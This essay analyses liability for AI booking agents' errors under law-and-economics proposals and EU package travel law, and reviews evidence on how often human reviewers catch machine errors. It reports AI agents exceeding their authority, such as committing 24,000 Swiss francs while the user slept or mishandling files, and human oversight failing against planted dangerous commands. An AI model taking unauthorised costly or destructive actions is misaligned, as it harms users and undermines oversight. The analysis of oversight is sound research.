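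In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies the law and economics of human agents to AI agents. He warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work less well on software that makes decisions people cannot interpret, at great speed and scale. If so, courts will find it hard to decide what counts as good supervision of an AI agent, which favours a rule that does not require them to decide. Comparing the AI agent with an employee still leaves some errors uncompensated. For example, the agency would not pay if its AI agent accepted a false price from a hotel, because a careful clerk might also have accepted it.

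Employers can also escape liability when an employee abandons the job for purposes of his own, which lawyers call a frolic. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) applies this idea to an AI agent that drifts away from any goal its user approved. Under its scheme, the developer is strictly liable and the user is not liable. A travel agency might try the same argument against a customer, but in California, AB 316 would probably prevent it from defending itself by saying the agent acted on its own.

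Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, based on how the system is designed, for agents that are still pursuing an approved goal. The agent must ask for confirmation before any high-risk action, such as an irreversible or financially significant one. It must also show how certain it is, periodically check that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. In his example, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao argues that a general request for access should not authorise a payment of that size, and that the court should examine the log to see whether the man had a meaningful chance to stop the agent.

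In the Naples case, such a log would be good evidence of what the agent did wrong, since it would contain the flight to Rome, the ambiguous request and the order for a room in Florida. Like any record of approvals, it would be weaker evidence of human care. Yao sees an advantage in asking courts to look for specific design features, since judges can verify these without assessing the quality of the AI's output. He also accepts that people may get used to confirmation requests and recommends experiments to test whether the requests work.

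If logs are missing, Yao would let a court draw inferences against the business that controlled them. This gives businesses a good reason to keep records, but a business can keep complete records of careless approvals. His standard mainly rewards businesses for providing an opportunity for review. It would reward the quality of the review only if courts also used the logs to examine what reviewers had changed or rejected.

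Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, would place more of the responsibility on developers. American product liability is strict for manufacturing flaws, but for design flaws courts usually ask whether a safer design was reasonably possible. Errors caused by bad training data usually count as design flaws. Herbosch suggests treating bad data as a manufacturing flaw instead, which would make the developer liable however careful it was. Deployers would still be liable for negligence if they knew an agent's risks and used it recklessly.

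Strict liability for the developer does not depend on how the deployer reviews the agent's work, so it does not reward the deployer for reviewing well, or at all. It may also do little for a traveller booked into the wrong room, because product liability, including under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, generally does not cover purely financial loss. Under the deployer's part of the scheme, if an agency's responsibility grows with what it knows, measuring the agent's errors could increase the agency's liability. Courts can reduce that problem by asking what the agency could have found out. Herbosch moves towards this by proposing to tie responsibility to a user's capacity to make an informed decision.

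Herbosch also suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, under which a careless doctor pays the patient's total loss multiplied by the probability that the carelessness caused it. Suppose a court expected attentive review, which catches 80% of errors. An agency that did no review would owe $240 for a $300 error. If an employee had glanced at the booking, the agency would still owe about $237. A glance misses 95 of every 100 errors, and an attentive reader would have caught 75 of those 95, assuming that attentive readers catch every error that a glance does. The glance would therefore reduce what the agency owes by only about $3.

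The table shows how these rules affect the invented agency's own expected cost per flagged booking. The figures are based on the same costs and catch rates as before, a 6% error rate among flagged bookings, and the assumption that a careful clerk would have avoided all the errors.

| Rule | No review | Glance | Attentive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency pays as it would for a careless employee | $18.00 | $17.30 | $5.60 |
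| Any logged approval counts as reasonable care | $18.00 | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| Only attentive reading counts, with damages for the lost chance | $14.40 | $13.70 | $2.00 |
| Only the developer pays | $0.00 | $0.20 | $2.00 |

The agency chooses attentive reading if it must pay for the agent's errors as it would for an employee's, or if the court accepts nothing less. It chooses a glance if any logged approval is enough, and no review if only the developer pays. The agency pays less when the court requires attentive reading than when it treats the agent like an employee, because travellers or the developer bear the cost of errors that even a good reviewer misses. But the requirement works only if the court can tell an attentive reading from a glance.

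## When human review catches little: evidence from insurance, law, medicine and software

Approval logs look much the same for defensive review, nominal review and review weakened by automation bias. In defensive review, employees read too much. They can catch most errors, but the review may cost more than those errors would have. In nominal review, employees hardly read at all and catch few errors because they lack time, information or power. Employees who have all of these and read carefully may still miss errors through automation bias, because they trust the machine's output too much.

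When human review catches few errors, the remedy depends on the cause. If the review is thorough but costs more than it is worth, the business should do less of it. A reviewer who has only ten seconds per case needs more time or a different job, but more time may do little for one who trusts the machine. A business should usually be able to tell these causes apart by planting errors to see how many reviewers catch, then changing one working condition and measuring again.

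| What is happening | Planted errors caught | Change that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough review that costs more than it saves | Most | Remove the liability. The business reviews less, and customers are hardly worse off. |
| Nominal review | Few | Give reviewers time, the full file and authority to refuse. They catch many more. |
| Honest review weakened by automation bias | Few | Hide the machine's answer until reviewers have given their own. They catch many more. |

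### Medicine: care that protects the doctor

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, compared doctors who faced more malpractice liability with doctors who faced less, using data on elderly Americans hospitalized with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 or 1990. In states that limited liability directly, for example by capping damages, the limits reduced spending on these patients by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Evidently, some of the care doctors gave under heavier liability did little for the patients.

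In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied an American military rule that barred service members from suing over negligent treatment in a military hospital. Their families could sue, as could any patient of a civilian hospital. When the military closed a base hospital, service members who moved to civilian care gained the right to sue, which their families already had. From such comparisons, Frakes and Gruber find suggestive evidence that immunity lowers inpatient spending, by an estimated 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

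The military study is the closer parallel to a travel agency because military doctors earn a salary, so they gain nothing from ordering an extra test, just as an agency earns nothing by reading a booking twice. Civilian doctors often earn extra income from extra tests, which could explain part of the spending. Both studies measure waste only at the margin, and a saving of 5% leaves nearly all the care in place. They don't show that doctors would be just as careful with no legal or professional duties.

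### Insurance: 1.2 seconds per denial

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, seem to have checked claims far too little before denying them. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis). Software compared each test or procedure with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepted it. Doctors then denied the mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed that they had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

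*Flow-by-Flow*, a 2026 paper on governing AI output, proposes multiplying the number of cases by the time a proper review takes, then comparing the result with the hours reviewers have. One Cigna doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. With roughly 320 working hours in those two months, she had less than ten seconds per claim, even if she did nothing else. A later ProPublica report describes company dashboards that allowed four minutes for a prior authorisation, a decision on whether to cover treatment in advance. At that pace, her claims would have kept about 25 doctors busy full-time for the two months. A former employee recalled reviewers complaining that even four minutes was too short to do the job well.

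Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and does not deny anyone care, because the reviews happen after treatment. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, an article in the trade publication Becker's, quotes a spokesperson who "categorically" rejected the account. The documents do not show how many denials were wrong. The time per claim is strong evidence that the doctors' review was nominal, but the list itself could have been fairly accurate.

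Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screened and a doctor reviewed, could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system's list, and expected to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, probably less than a real review would have cost. The duty to review had protected patients partly by making denials expensive, and bulk signatures removed most of that expense. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal. A travel agency could be similarly tempted to sign off in bulk when its AI agent refuses small refunds.

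Two Cigna members sued the company in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, they alleged that it had not given insurance claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. In March 2025 the court dismissed some of their legal claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the reviews had been adequate.

California's legislature responded to the wider use of such software with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny a claim as medically unnecessary, and that person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, which a doctor cannot do without opening the file. But California already required a qualified professional to make these denials. SB 1120 sets no minimum time for them, and it leaves regulators to find out whether reviewers considered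 what the law requires. Employers that fund their own health plans also fall largely outside state insurance law.

### Law: checks that are easy and still missing

Lawyers have a stronger personal reason to check than Cigna's doctors had, because American courts can punish the person who signs a filing. The check is also easy, because a lawyer who looks up a case that an AI tool has invented will not find it.

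Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which courts found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In October, Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026 by mid-October.

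The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models, which would mean that the tools are inventing fewer cases, not that lawyers are checking more. The recent figures may also be incomplete, because some decisions seem to enter the database late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, 944 of the 2,334 cases now in the database date from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of them after that year ended.

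This evidence does not show what share of lawyers check properly. Charlotin states that the database does not track all fake citations or all AI use in court. The 2,334 cases could be rare lapses among millions of careful filings, or the few that judges noticed among many more. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 referred to works that do not exist. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Nobody has published a comparable audit of court filings.

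The penalties may also be too small to change behavior much. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers, and the median payment was $3,000 where the court ordered one. If checking a brief takes an hour that the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300, a $3,000 penalty justifies the check only when skipping it carries more than a 10% chance of being caught with an invented case. Lawyers also risk embarrassment and suspension, and one lawyer's case ended in payments of over $110,000. Even so, a rational person who is personally liable but unlikely to be caught can have little reason to check.

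### Software: approving 97% of requests

The largest published record of people approving an AI agent's actions comes from programmers. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can ask permission before it runs a command. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they do object when the question is broader and comes less often.

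Most commands are safe, so approving 97% of them could be correct. Anthropic therefore also ran a test with planted commands. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

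Anthropic sells the product. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they may have taken less care than people at work. The company also found that 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. But those figures cover only sessions that a safety system had flagged, and users chose their own mode.

The overlap between what the human and automatic checks miss matters more for a business that wants to combine them. The automatic checker missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. A person reviewing the commands that the software let through would therefore have caught about 5% of the dangerous ones. If human reviewers at a travel agency miss the same errors as its screening program, having them check what the program approves will add little.

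Users often stop reviewing altogether. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had allowed all actions in advance, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but didn't make clear what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue more than trust.

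These users usually bear the loss themselves when an agent deletes their work. Liability for errors gives people a reason to care about the outcome, but it does not make hundreds of approval requests a day easier to review. A travel agency liable for its AI agent's errors would do better to reduce the number of requests than to warn its employees about the cost of mistakes.

### Careful reviewers who miss errors

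Many reviewers do make an effort. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the basic tests provided but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). When they failed to fix a defect and rated their confidence, 79% of the ratings were at least four out of five.

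In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but in only 40 did they examine a risk specific to the task. In 35 they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in 30 they recognised it. One defect left refunds out of a customer's balance. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal it, but entering a charge with an equal refund would. Similarly, a booking reviewer can confirm that the dates and price look right but fail to ask which Naples the traveller meant.

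Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that uses websites, which is closer to travel booking. Twelve employees of a technology company supervised it on three tasks. Together, they and the agent got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to add a pizza to an online basket, but in ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The researchers later built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another twelve participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The groups were small, but the result suggests that an agency can't judge how well a review screen works by how quickly its staff work.

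Medical experiments show more directly how wrong suggestions can mislead reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

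That comparison combines the loss of good advice with the harm of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that separates the two effects and finds that wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below the unaided level. The professionals would probably have done better by recording their own judgment first.

Correcting the machine can also take more work than agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels and corrected fewer wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. At a travel agency, approving a booking may take one click, while rejecting it means writing to the traveller and searching again. Some reviewers notice a problem and still leave it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts judged AI ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted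 errors in some of the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of the cases where the AI was correct.

Rare errors are even harder to catch. People who search images for a target miss it far more often when it seldom appears, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that this also affects trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals missed more than half the targets when 10% of the items were targets. Errors are rarer than that in the invented travel agency, where 1% of bookings are wrong.

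Adding reviewers may not help. If each of three reviewers independently misses 55% of errors, a majority vote misses about 57%. Letting any one of them stop a booking would reduce that to about 17%, but would cause more false alarms. Even the 17% is optimistic, because reviewers who encounter equally few errors tend to make the same mistakes.

The evidence that more review time helps is weaker. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. But fixing a defect also takes time, so the difference does not show how much a longer review would help. An agency could test this by planting the same errors in two batches of bookings and giving reviewers twice as long to check one batch.

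The earlier calculations assumed that attentive employees catch 80% of errors. At a cost of $2.00 per reading and an average of $3.00 of errors per booking, reading every booking saves money only if reviewers catch at least 67%. Reading the riskiest 10% saves money if they catch at least 11% of the errors in those bookings. The programmers who fixed 39% of hidden defects would easily exceed the lower threshold. Anthropic's testers would also exceed it early in a session, but not after fifty requests. That decline matters because the agency flags 100 bookings a day. Errors are also more common among the flagged bookings, 6% of which are wrong.

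### Does the booking clerk take the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human, even if she had little control over the failure. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, responded wrongly. Elish argues that the focus on their errors drew attention away from the automation that had left them badly prepared.

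Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a person can be blamed more for missing a problem when an AI had correctly detected it. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, described a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the bleed, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, and 73% when an AI had detected the bleed and the radiologist disagreed. For the cancer, the figures were about 65% and 79%. When the AI had also missed the problem, participants sided with the patient about as often as when the radiologist had used no AI.

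A doctor who knows this has a reason to follow the AI even when her judgment is better. A clerk who approves a booking that the software flagged could face similar criticism, although disputes over hotel rooms seldom reach a jury. The agency could respond by having her reject every flagged booking, which is costly, or, worse, by flagging fewer bookings.

Courts do not always punish the person closest to an error. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules with a brief that cited authorities invented by AI, but fined only two of them. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the local counsel, who was not fined, had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. The judge seems to have considered how much chance the local counsel had to catch the errors.

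Another case looks more like Elish's pattern, although the person penalized had far more control than a crumple zone implies. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose court filing quoted passages that did not exist. He had to pay $2,500 himself, while his firm, which had written rules on AI and had trained over 200 staff, was not sanctioned. He chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and when he corrected the filing he deleted only the quotation marks, so it still misdescribed the cases.

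A booking clerk has much less control, since she did not choose the agent and her employer decides how many bookings she reads. The traveller will normally claim against the agency, which is also liable for its employees' carelessness, so the clerk usually doesn't bear the financial loss. She may, however, receive a warning or lose her job over a booking she approved. Elish's idea therefore fits discipline within the agency better than it fits compensation for the traveller.

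It may fit the traveller better than the clerk if a court counts her click on a confirmation screen against her, even though she could not control how the agent searched.

### Where review did catch errors

Reviewers do well in some settings. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a court may rule against someone who never answered a claim, often over a debt. The reviewer works through a list of legal requirements, and the assistant cites the evidence for each. Across 204 paired comparisons, people with the assistant were more accurate and 24% to 34% faster. Checking a hotel booking is a similar task, since a screen could show the traveller's words beside the hotel's city, the dates and the cancellation terms.

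A general explanation seems to help reviewers less than citations, which give them something to compare with the machine's answer. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested an automated aid that recommended manoeuvres, and found that making the aid more transparent had no significant benefit when its recommendations were wrong. Participants did show some judgment, following 57% of its wrong recommendations and 75% of its correct ones.

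Feedback also appears to help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants chose better checks but did not check more often. Practice may explain some of the gain. A visible failure had a shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. An agency that tells reviewers about planted errors they missed would probably have to keep doing so.

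Skill also matters. In the same study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. For an agency, an experienced travel clerk might therefore be a better reviewer than someone who only knows the software well.

A reviewer outside the original process can also reach a different result. Nick van Terheyden, one of the patients in ProPublica's account, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay $350 for a blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The independent doctor had the file, the expertise and the power to reverse the decision, all of which the bulk sign-off lacked. The case took seven months, and one appeal is little evidence of how often outside review succeeds.

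Review also works better when a person has fewer actions to approve. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that approving an agent's actions one by one defeats the purpose of using it, while looking only at overall patterns comes too late to prevent some harms. They propose that people set rules and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, then inspect the results and revise the rules. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not test it. A travel agency could use the comparison of the hotel's country with the flight's destination as one such rule. A clerk alerted by it would know what to look for when opening the Florida booking.

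## Liability for booking errors in European package travel law

*Directive (EU) 2015/2302 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) lets a traveller who buys a package holiday in the European Union claim for a booking error without proving that anyone was careless. Member states must write the directive into their national law, and they generally may not give travellers more or less protection than it does. It was written with travel agents and booking websites in mind, but it does not exempt bookings made by AI agents.

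An earlier directive, from 1990, left booking errors to each country's own law. In England, it was unclear whether a travel agent acted for the customer, the tour operator or itself. Prager explains in *Collective Commentary about the New Package Travel Directive* that a customer whose request went missing might have had a claim against the travel agent, the tour operator or neither, depending on whom the agent acted for.

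### Packages and the businesses that sell them

A package combines at least two different types of travel service for the same trip, so a flight and a hotel can form a package but two hotels cannot. The types are passenger transport, accommodation, vehicle hire and other tourist services, such as guided tours. One business may combine the services in a single contract. Separate contracts with the airline and the hotel can also form a package if the traveller chooses both at one point of sale before agreeing to pay, or if she pays one inclusive price. A package can also arise across two websites if the first seller passes the traveller's name, payment details and email address to the second and she books there within 24 hours.

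The organiser is the business that combines the services and sells them, or that passes on the traveller's details in the two-website case. A retailer sells packages that an organiser has put together. An online agency whose AI agent assembles a flight and a hotel at the traveller's request is an organiser, even if it calls itself an intermediary. If the AI agent only sells a tour operator's ready-made holidays, the agency is a retailer.

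The directive also covers linked travel arrangements, a looser combination in which the traveller makes a separate contract for each service. A business either helps her choose and pay for each service separately during one visit, or directs her to a second seller within 24 hours of the first booking.

### Two grounds for liability

Under Article 21 of the directive, a "trader" is liable for errors caused by technical defects in the booking system if the defects are attributable to it. A trader that has agreed to arrange the booking of a package, or of services in a linked travel arrangement, is also liable for errors made during the booking process. The term "trader" covers organisers, retailers, airlines and hotels.

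The rule on the booking process does not require the error to be connected to the trader's own conduct. Prager reads it as covering mistakes by other companies, even when the travel agent did nothing wrong. The traveller claims against the business she dealt with, which may then try to recover the money from whoever caused the error. An earlier draft reproduced in the *Collective Commentary* would have made only retailers liable.

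An AI agent's misreading of a request is not obviously a technical defect. A server that drops half an order is clearly defective, but a language model that picks the wrong city named Naples may be working about as well as its developer expected. The distinction hardly matters for a package that the agency agreed to book, since the error happened during the booking process either way. It could matter for a hotel whose own reservation agent makes an error on a trip that another company agreed to arrange.

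### Two defences

The trader does not have to pay if the error is attributable to the traveller or if unavoidable and extraordinary circumstances caused it. Prager assumes that the traveller must prove there was an error, and that the trader must then prove that one of these exceptions applies.

Circumstances are unavoidable and extraordinary only if they were beyond the trader's control and their consequences could not have been avoided even if all reasonable measures had been taken. Prager thinks a defect in the trader's own system will almost never qualify, because the trader controls the system and can test and upgrade it. Another chapter of the *Collective Commentary* calls the defence "pointless" for booking errors, since it is hard to imagine a case that would fit.

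EU courts have also interpreted similar wording strictly in the law on cancelled flights. In *Wallentin-Hermann v Alitalia*, which Prager expects courts to follow, the Court of Justice held that a technical problem with an aircraft is not extraordinary unless it stems from events that are outside the airline's normal activity and beyond its actual control. An agency that uses an AI agent every day would struggle to argue that the agent's occasional mistakes are outside its normal activity.

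An agency's own checking might help it under Article 21 only through the phrase "all reasonable measures". Prager sees two possible readings of the phrase in a case where the agency passes a request to a hotel and the hotel loses it. If the phrase refers to the agency's measures, the agency could succeed by showing that it sent the request and perhaps that it checked that the hotel had received it. If it refers to the measures of the company that made the mistake, the agency would need evidence about the hotel's record-keeping, possibly from another country, and the defence would rarely succeed. She considers this stricter reading more likely because Article 21 is meant to make traders answer for other companies' errors.

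Even the lenient reading would do less harm than a defence based on logged approvals, because an agency can't easily get a hotel's written confirmation of connecting rooms without asking the hotel about them.

### Three mistakes by an AI agent

A family books a package through an agency's AI agent and asks for two interconnecting rooms. The agent reserves two rooms but leaves out the request, and the hotel puts the parents and the children on different floors. This is close to Prager's example of a software glitch, and the agency is liable. It may owe only the cost of changing rooms, or it may have to pay for two rooms at another hotel.

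An employee who compared the conversation with the order could have noticed the missing request. If the agent had sent the request and the hotel had lost it, the order would have looked correct to the employee, but the agency would probably still be liable. The agency therefore has a reason to check with the hotel as well. If hotels lose one such request in fifty and rehousing a family costs $400, confirming a request is worth up to $8. A three-minute call by an employee who costs $30 an hour would cost $1.50. A program that requests written confirmation would be cheaper still, and Article 21 treats both methods the same way.

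Prager's second example involves two hotels in Sharm El Sheikh. A traveller wants the Queens Hotel but absent-mindedly asks for the Kings Hotel, and the agency books the Kings. Prager doubts that this is a booking error, since the agency booked what the traveller requested. If it is one, it is attributable to the traveller. But if the traveller asks for the Queens and the AI agent books the Kings, the agency is liable.

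The outcome of a claim depends on what the traveller typed or said, so a record of the conversation is much more useful than a record of approval. The agency may not have the conversation record if another company runs the assistant, as with hotel bookings in Google's AI Mode. If packages were sold this way, it could be hard for the traveller to prove the error and for the seller to prove its defence.

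A court may make the customer bear the risk of a misunderstood booking request. MTH Partner's *Travel law* describes a 2012 case in which a customer from Saxony wanted to fly to Porto. Her pronunciation was unclear, and the travel company's employee booked Bordeaux. A local court in Stuttgart ordered her to pay the €294 fare because she was responsible for making herself understood. The case involved a single flight and predates the 2015 Package Travel Directive, so it does not interpret Article 21 of that directive.

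A request for a hotel in "Naples" could mean the city in Italy or the one in Florida, but if the traveller bought the room as a package with a flight to Rome, the meaning is fairly clear. If the agent books a room in Florida anyway, a court should probably attribute the error to the agency, since the agent could have asked. If there were no flight and the customer lived in Florida, the agent's guess would look reasonable and the agency's defence would be stronger. Article 21 does not require the traveller to show that the agency was at fault, but whether the traveller was at fault can still decide the case.

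This gives the agency a reason to have its agent ask "Italy or Florida?" before booking. The question takes a few seconds and prevents most such errors, and if the traveller answers it wrongly, the mistake is hers.

### No credit for a human approval

An employee's approval of the booking doesn't reduce what the agency owes in any of these cases. If the AI agent reserved the Kings Hotel instead of the Queens and an employee then clicked "approve", the traveller has the same claim as if nobody had looked. This is true even if the agency proves that the employee was well trained and spent four minutes reading the booking.

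For errors that it can't blame on the traveller, the agency's position is therefore nearly the same as under strict liability in economic theory. Defensive review has no legal value, so only review that reduces losses from errors is worth paying for. The agency can replace an employee with a program that compares hotel names, or stop reading simple bookings once its AI agent has become accurate, without losing a legal defence.

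### A confirmation screen and the traveller's click

An agency can still try to defend itself with a recorded approval, but only if the approval comes from the traveller. For example, it might display "Naples, Florida, USA" before taking payment and ask her to confirm. If she clicks without reading, the agency can argue that she ordered the Florida room and that the error is attributable to her. The customer then performs the nominal review instead of the agency's employee.

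Under Article 23 of the directive, a traveller can't waive her rights, and she isn't bound by any contract term or statement of hers that "directly or indirectly waives or restricts" them. Ticking a box marked "I have checked everything and accept responsibility for any errors" should therefore have no effect. But if she merely confirms the hotel on a screen, she waives nothing. The agency would present her click as evidence of what she ordered, much as it would present a typed request for the Kings Hotel.

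A traveller who confirms a booking after the agent misread her request has a good argument that the error is not attributable to her. The error happened before the confirmation screen appeared, and she only failed to catch it. Article 21 excuses the trader from errors attributable to the traveller, but it contains no rule that another party's error becomes hers if she overlooks it. It also contains no rule for dividing a loss between them. A court that thinks both were careless may therefore feel that it has to place the whole loss on one of them, which makes the traveller's click more valuable to the trader than if it only reduced the damages.

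However, there are good reasons to want travellers to check. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. When an AI agent misreads a request, that may well be the traveller, who already knows where she wants to go.

Suppose the invented agency's agent again gets 1% of bookings wrong, at a loss of $300 each, and 80% of these errors are visible on a confirmation screen. A traveller who reads the screen spends 30 seconds, which costs her $0.25 if her time is worth $30 an hour, and catches 90% of the visible errors. If she clicks through in five seconds, she catches only 5% of all errors. Showing the screen costs the agency almost nothing.

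| Average per booking | Traveller reads the screen | Traveller clicks through |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the traveller's time | $0.25 | $0.04 |
| Loss from errors that remain | $0.84 | $2.85 |
| Total cost | $1.09 | $2.89 |
| Agency pays, if it is liable for all errors | $0.84 | $2.85 |
| Agency pays, if a click excuses it from visible errors | $0.60 | $0.60 |

Travellers are very good at checking bookings if they read them, but achieve almost nothing if they click through without reading. When the traveller reads the booking, the total is $1.09, well below the $1.76 that the agency could achieve by having an employee read the riskiest 10% of bookings.

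An agency that is liable for all errors saves $2.01 per booking if its customers read the screen, so it has a strong reason to make the screen easy to read. It could put the country in large type, or interrupt customers only when something looks odd. If any click excuses the agency from visible errors, it pays $0.60 per booking for hidden errors whether or not anyone reads the screen. It also has little reason to keep its selective review, which costs $0.20 per booking and would have to catch a third of the hidden errors to cover its cost. Reviewers who compare requests with bookings can't catch that many, because the hidden errors are problems such as false prices from a hotel.

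Making the traveller pay for errors she could have seen would give her a financial reason to read the booking details, but only if she knew how often the agent makes mistakes. At the true error rate of 1%, reading costs her an extra $0.21 and saves her $2.01 on average. If she believes the agent gets only one booking in 1,000 wrong, she expects reading to save her only $0.20, less than it costs, so she clicks through. Even when the agency must pay, she has some reason to read, since a refund won't give her back a lost day of her holiday.

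Calabresi later refined his test with Jon Hirschoff in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). They proposed placing the loss on the party best able to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. For booking errors, this test favours placing the loss on the agency. The traveller knows what she wants, but the agency knows how often its AI agent is wrong and which bookings are risky, and it decides what the screen displays and when it appears. A liable agency can ask the traveller to check only the details she can easily check, while she has no way to make the agency check anything.

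Customers are also less likely to catch a booking error if the confirmation is unclear. A couple from Washington sued British Airways after they asked for flights to Granada in Spain and received tickets to Grenada in the Caribbean. According to the South China Morning Post's *Couple sues British Airways over Grenada-Granada holiday mix-up*, they said that their electronic ticket showed "Grenada" but no country, airport code or flight duration. A customer could read that ticket carefully and still think "Grenada" was an alternative spelling of "Granada".

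A reasonable rule would hold the traveller responsible only if the agency showed her the specific problem. If the screen said "Your flight is to Rome, but this hotel is in Florida. Book it anyway?" and she chose yes, the agency has done what it could and the mistake is probably hers. A general "confirm" button under twelve lines of details should count for much less, particularly if it appears on every booking. Programmers approved dangerous commands more readily after dozens of approval requests, and travellers are unlikely to be more careful.

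### Recovering the money from suppliers and developers

Article 22 of the directive also requires member states to give an agency that has paid for a booking error a right to seek redress from "any third parties which contributed to the event". In the interconnecting rooms case, that could be the hotel that lost the request. The wording seems broad enough to include an AI developer whose model caused the mistake, which would give the developer some reason to improve the agent.

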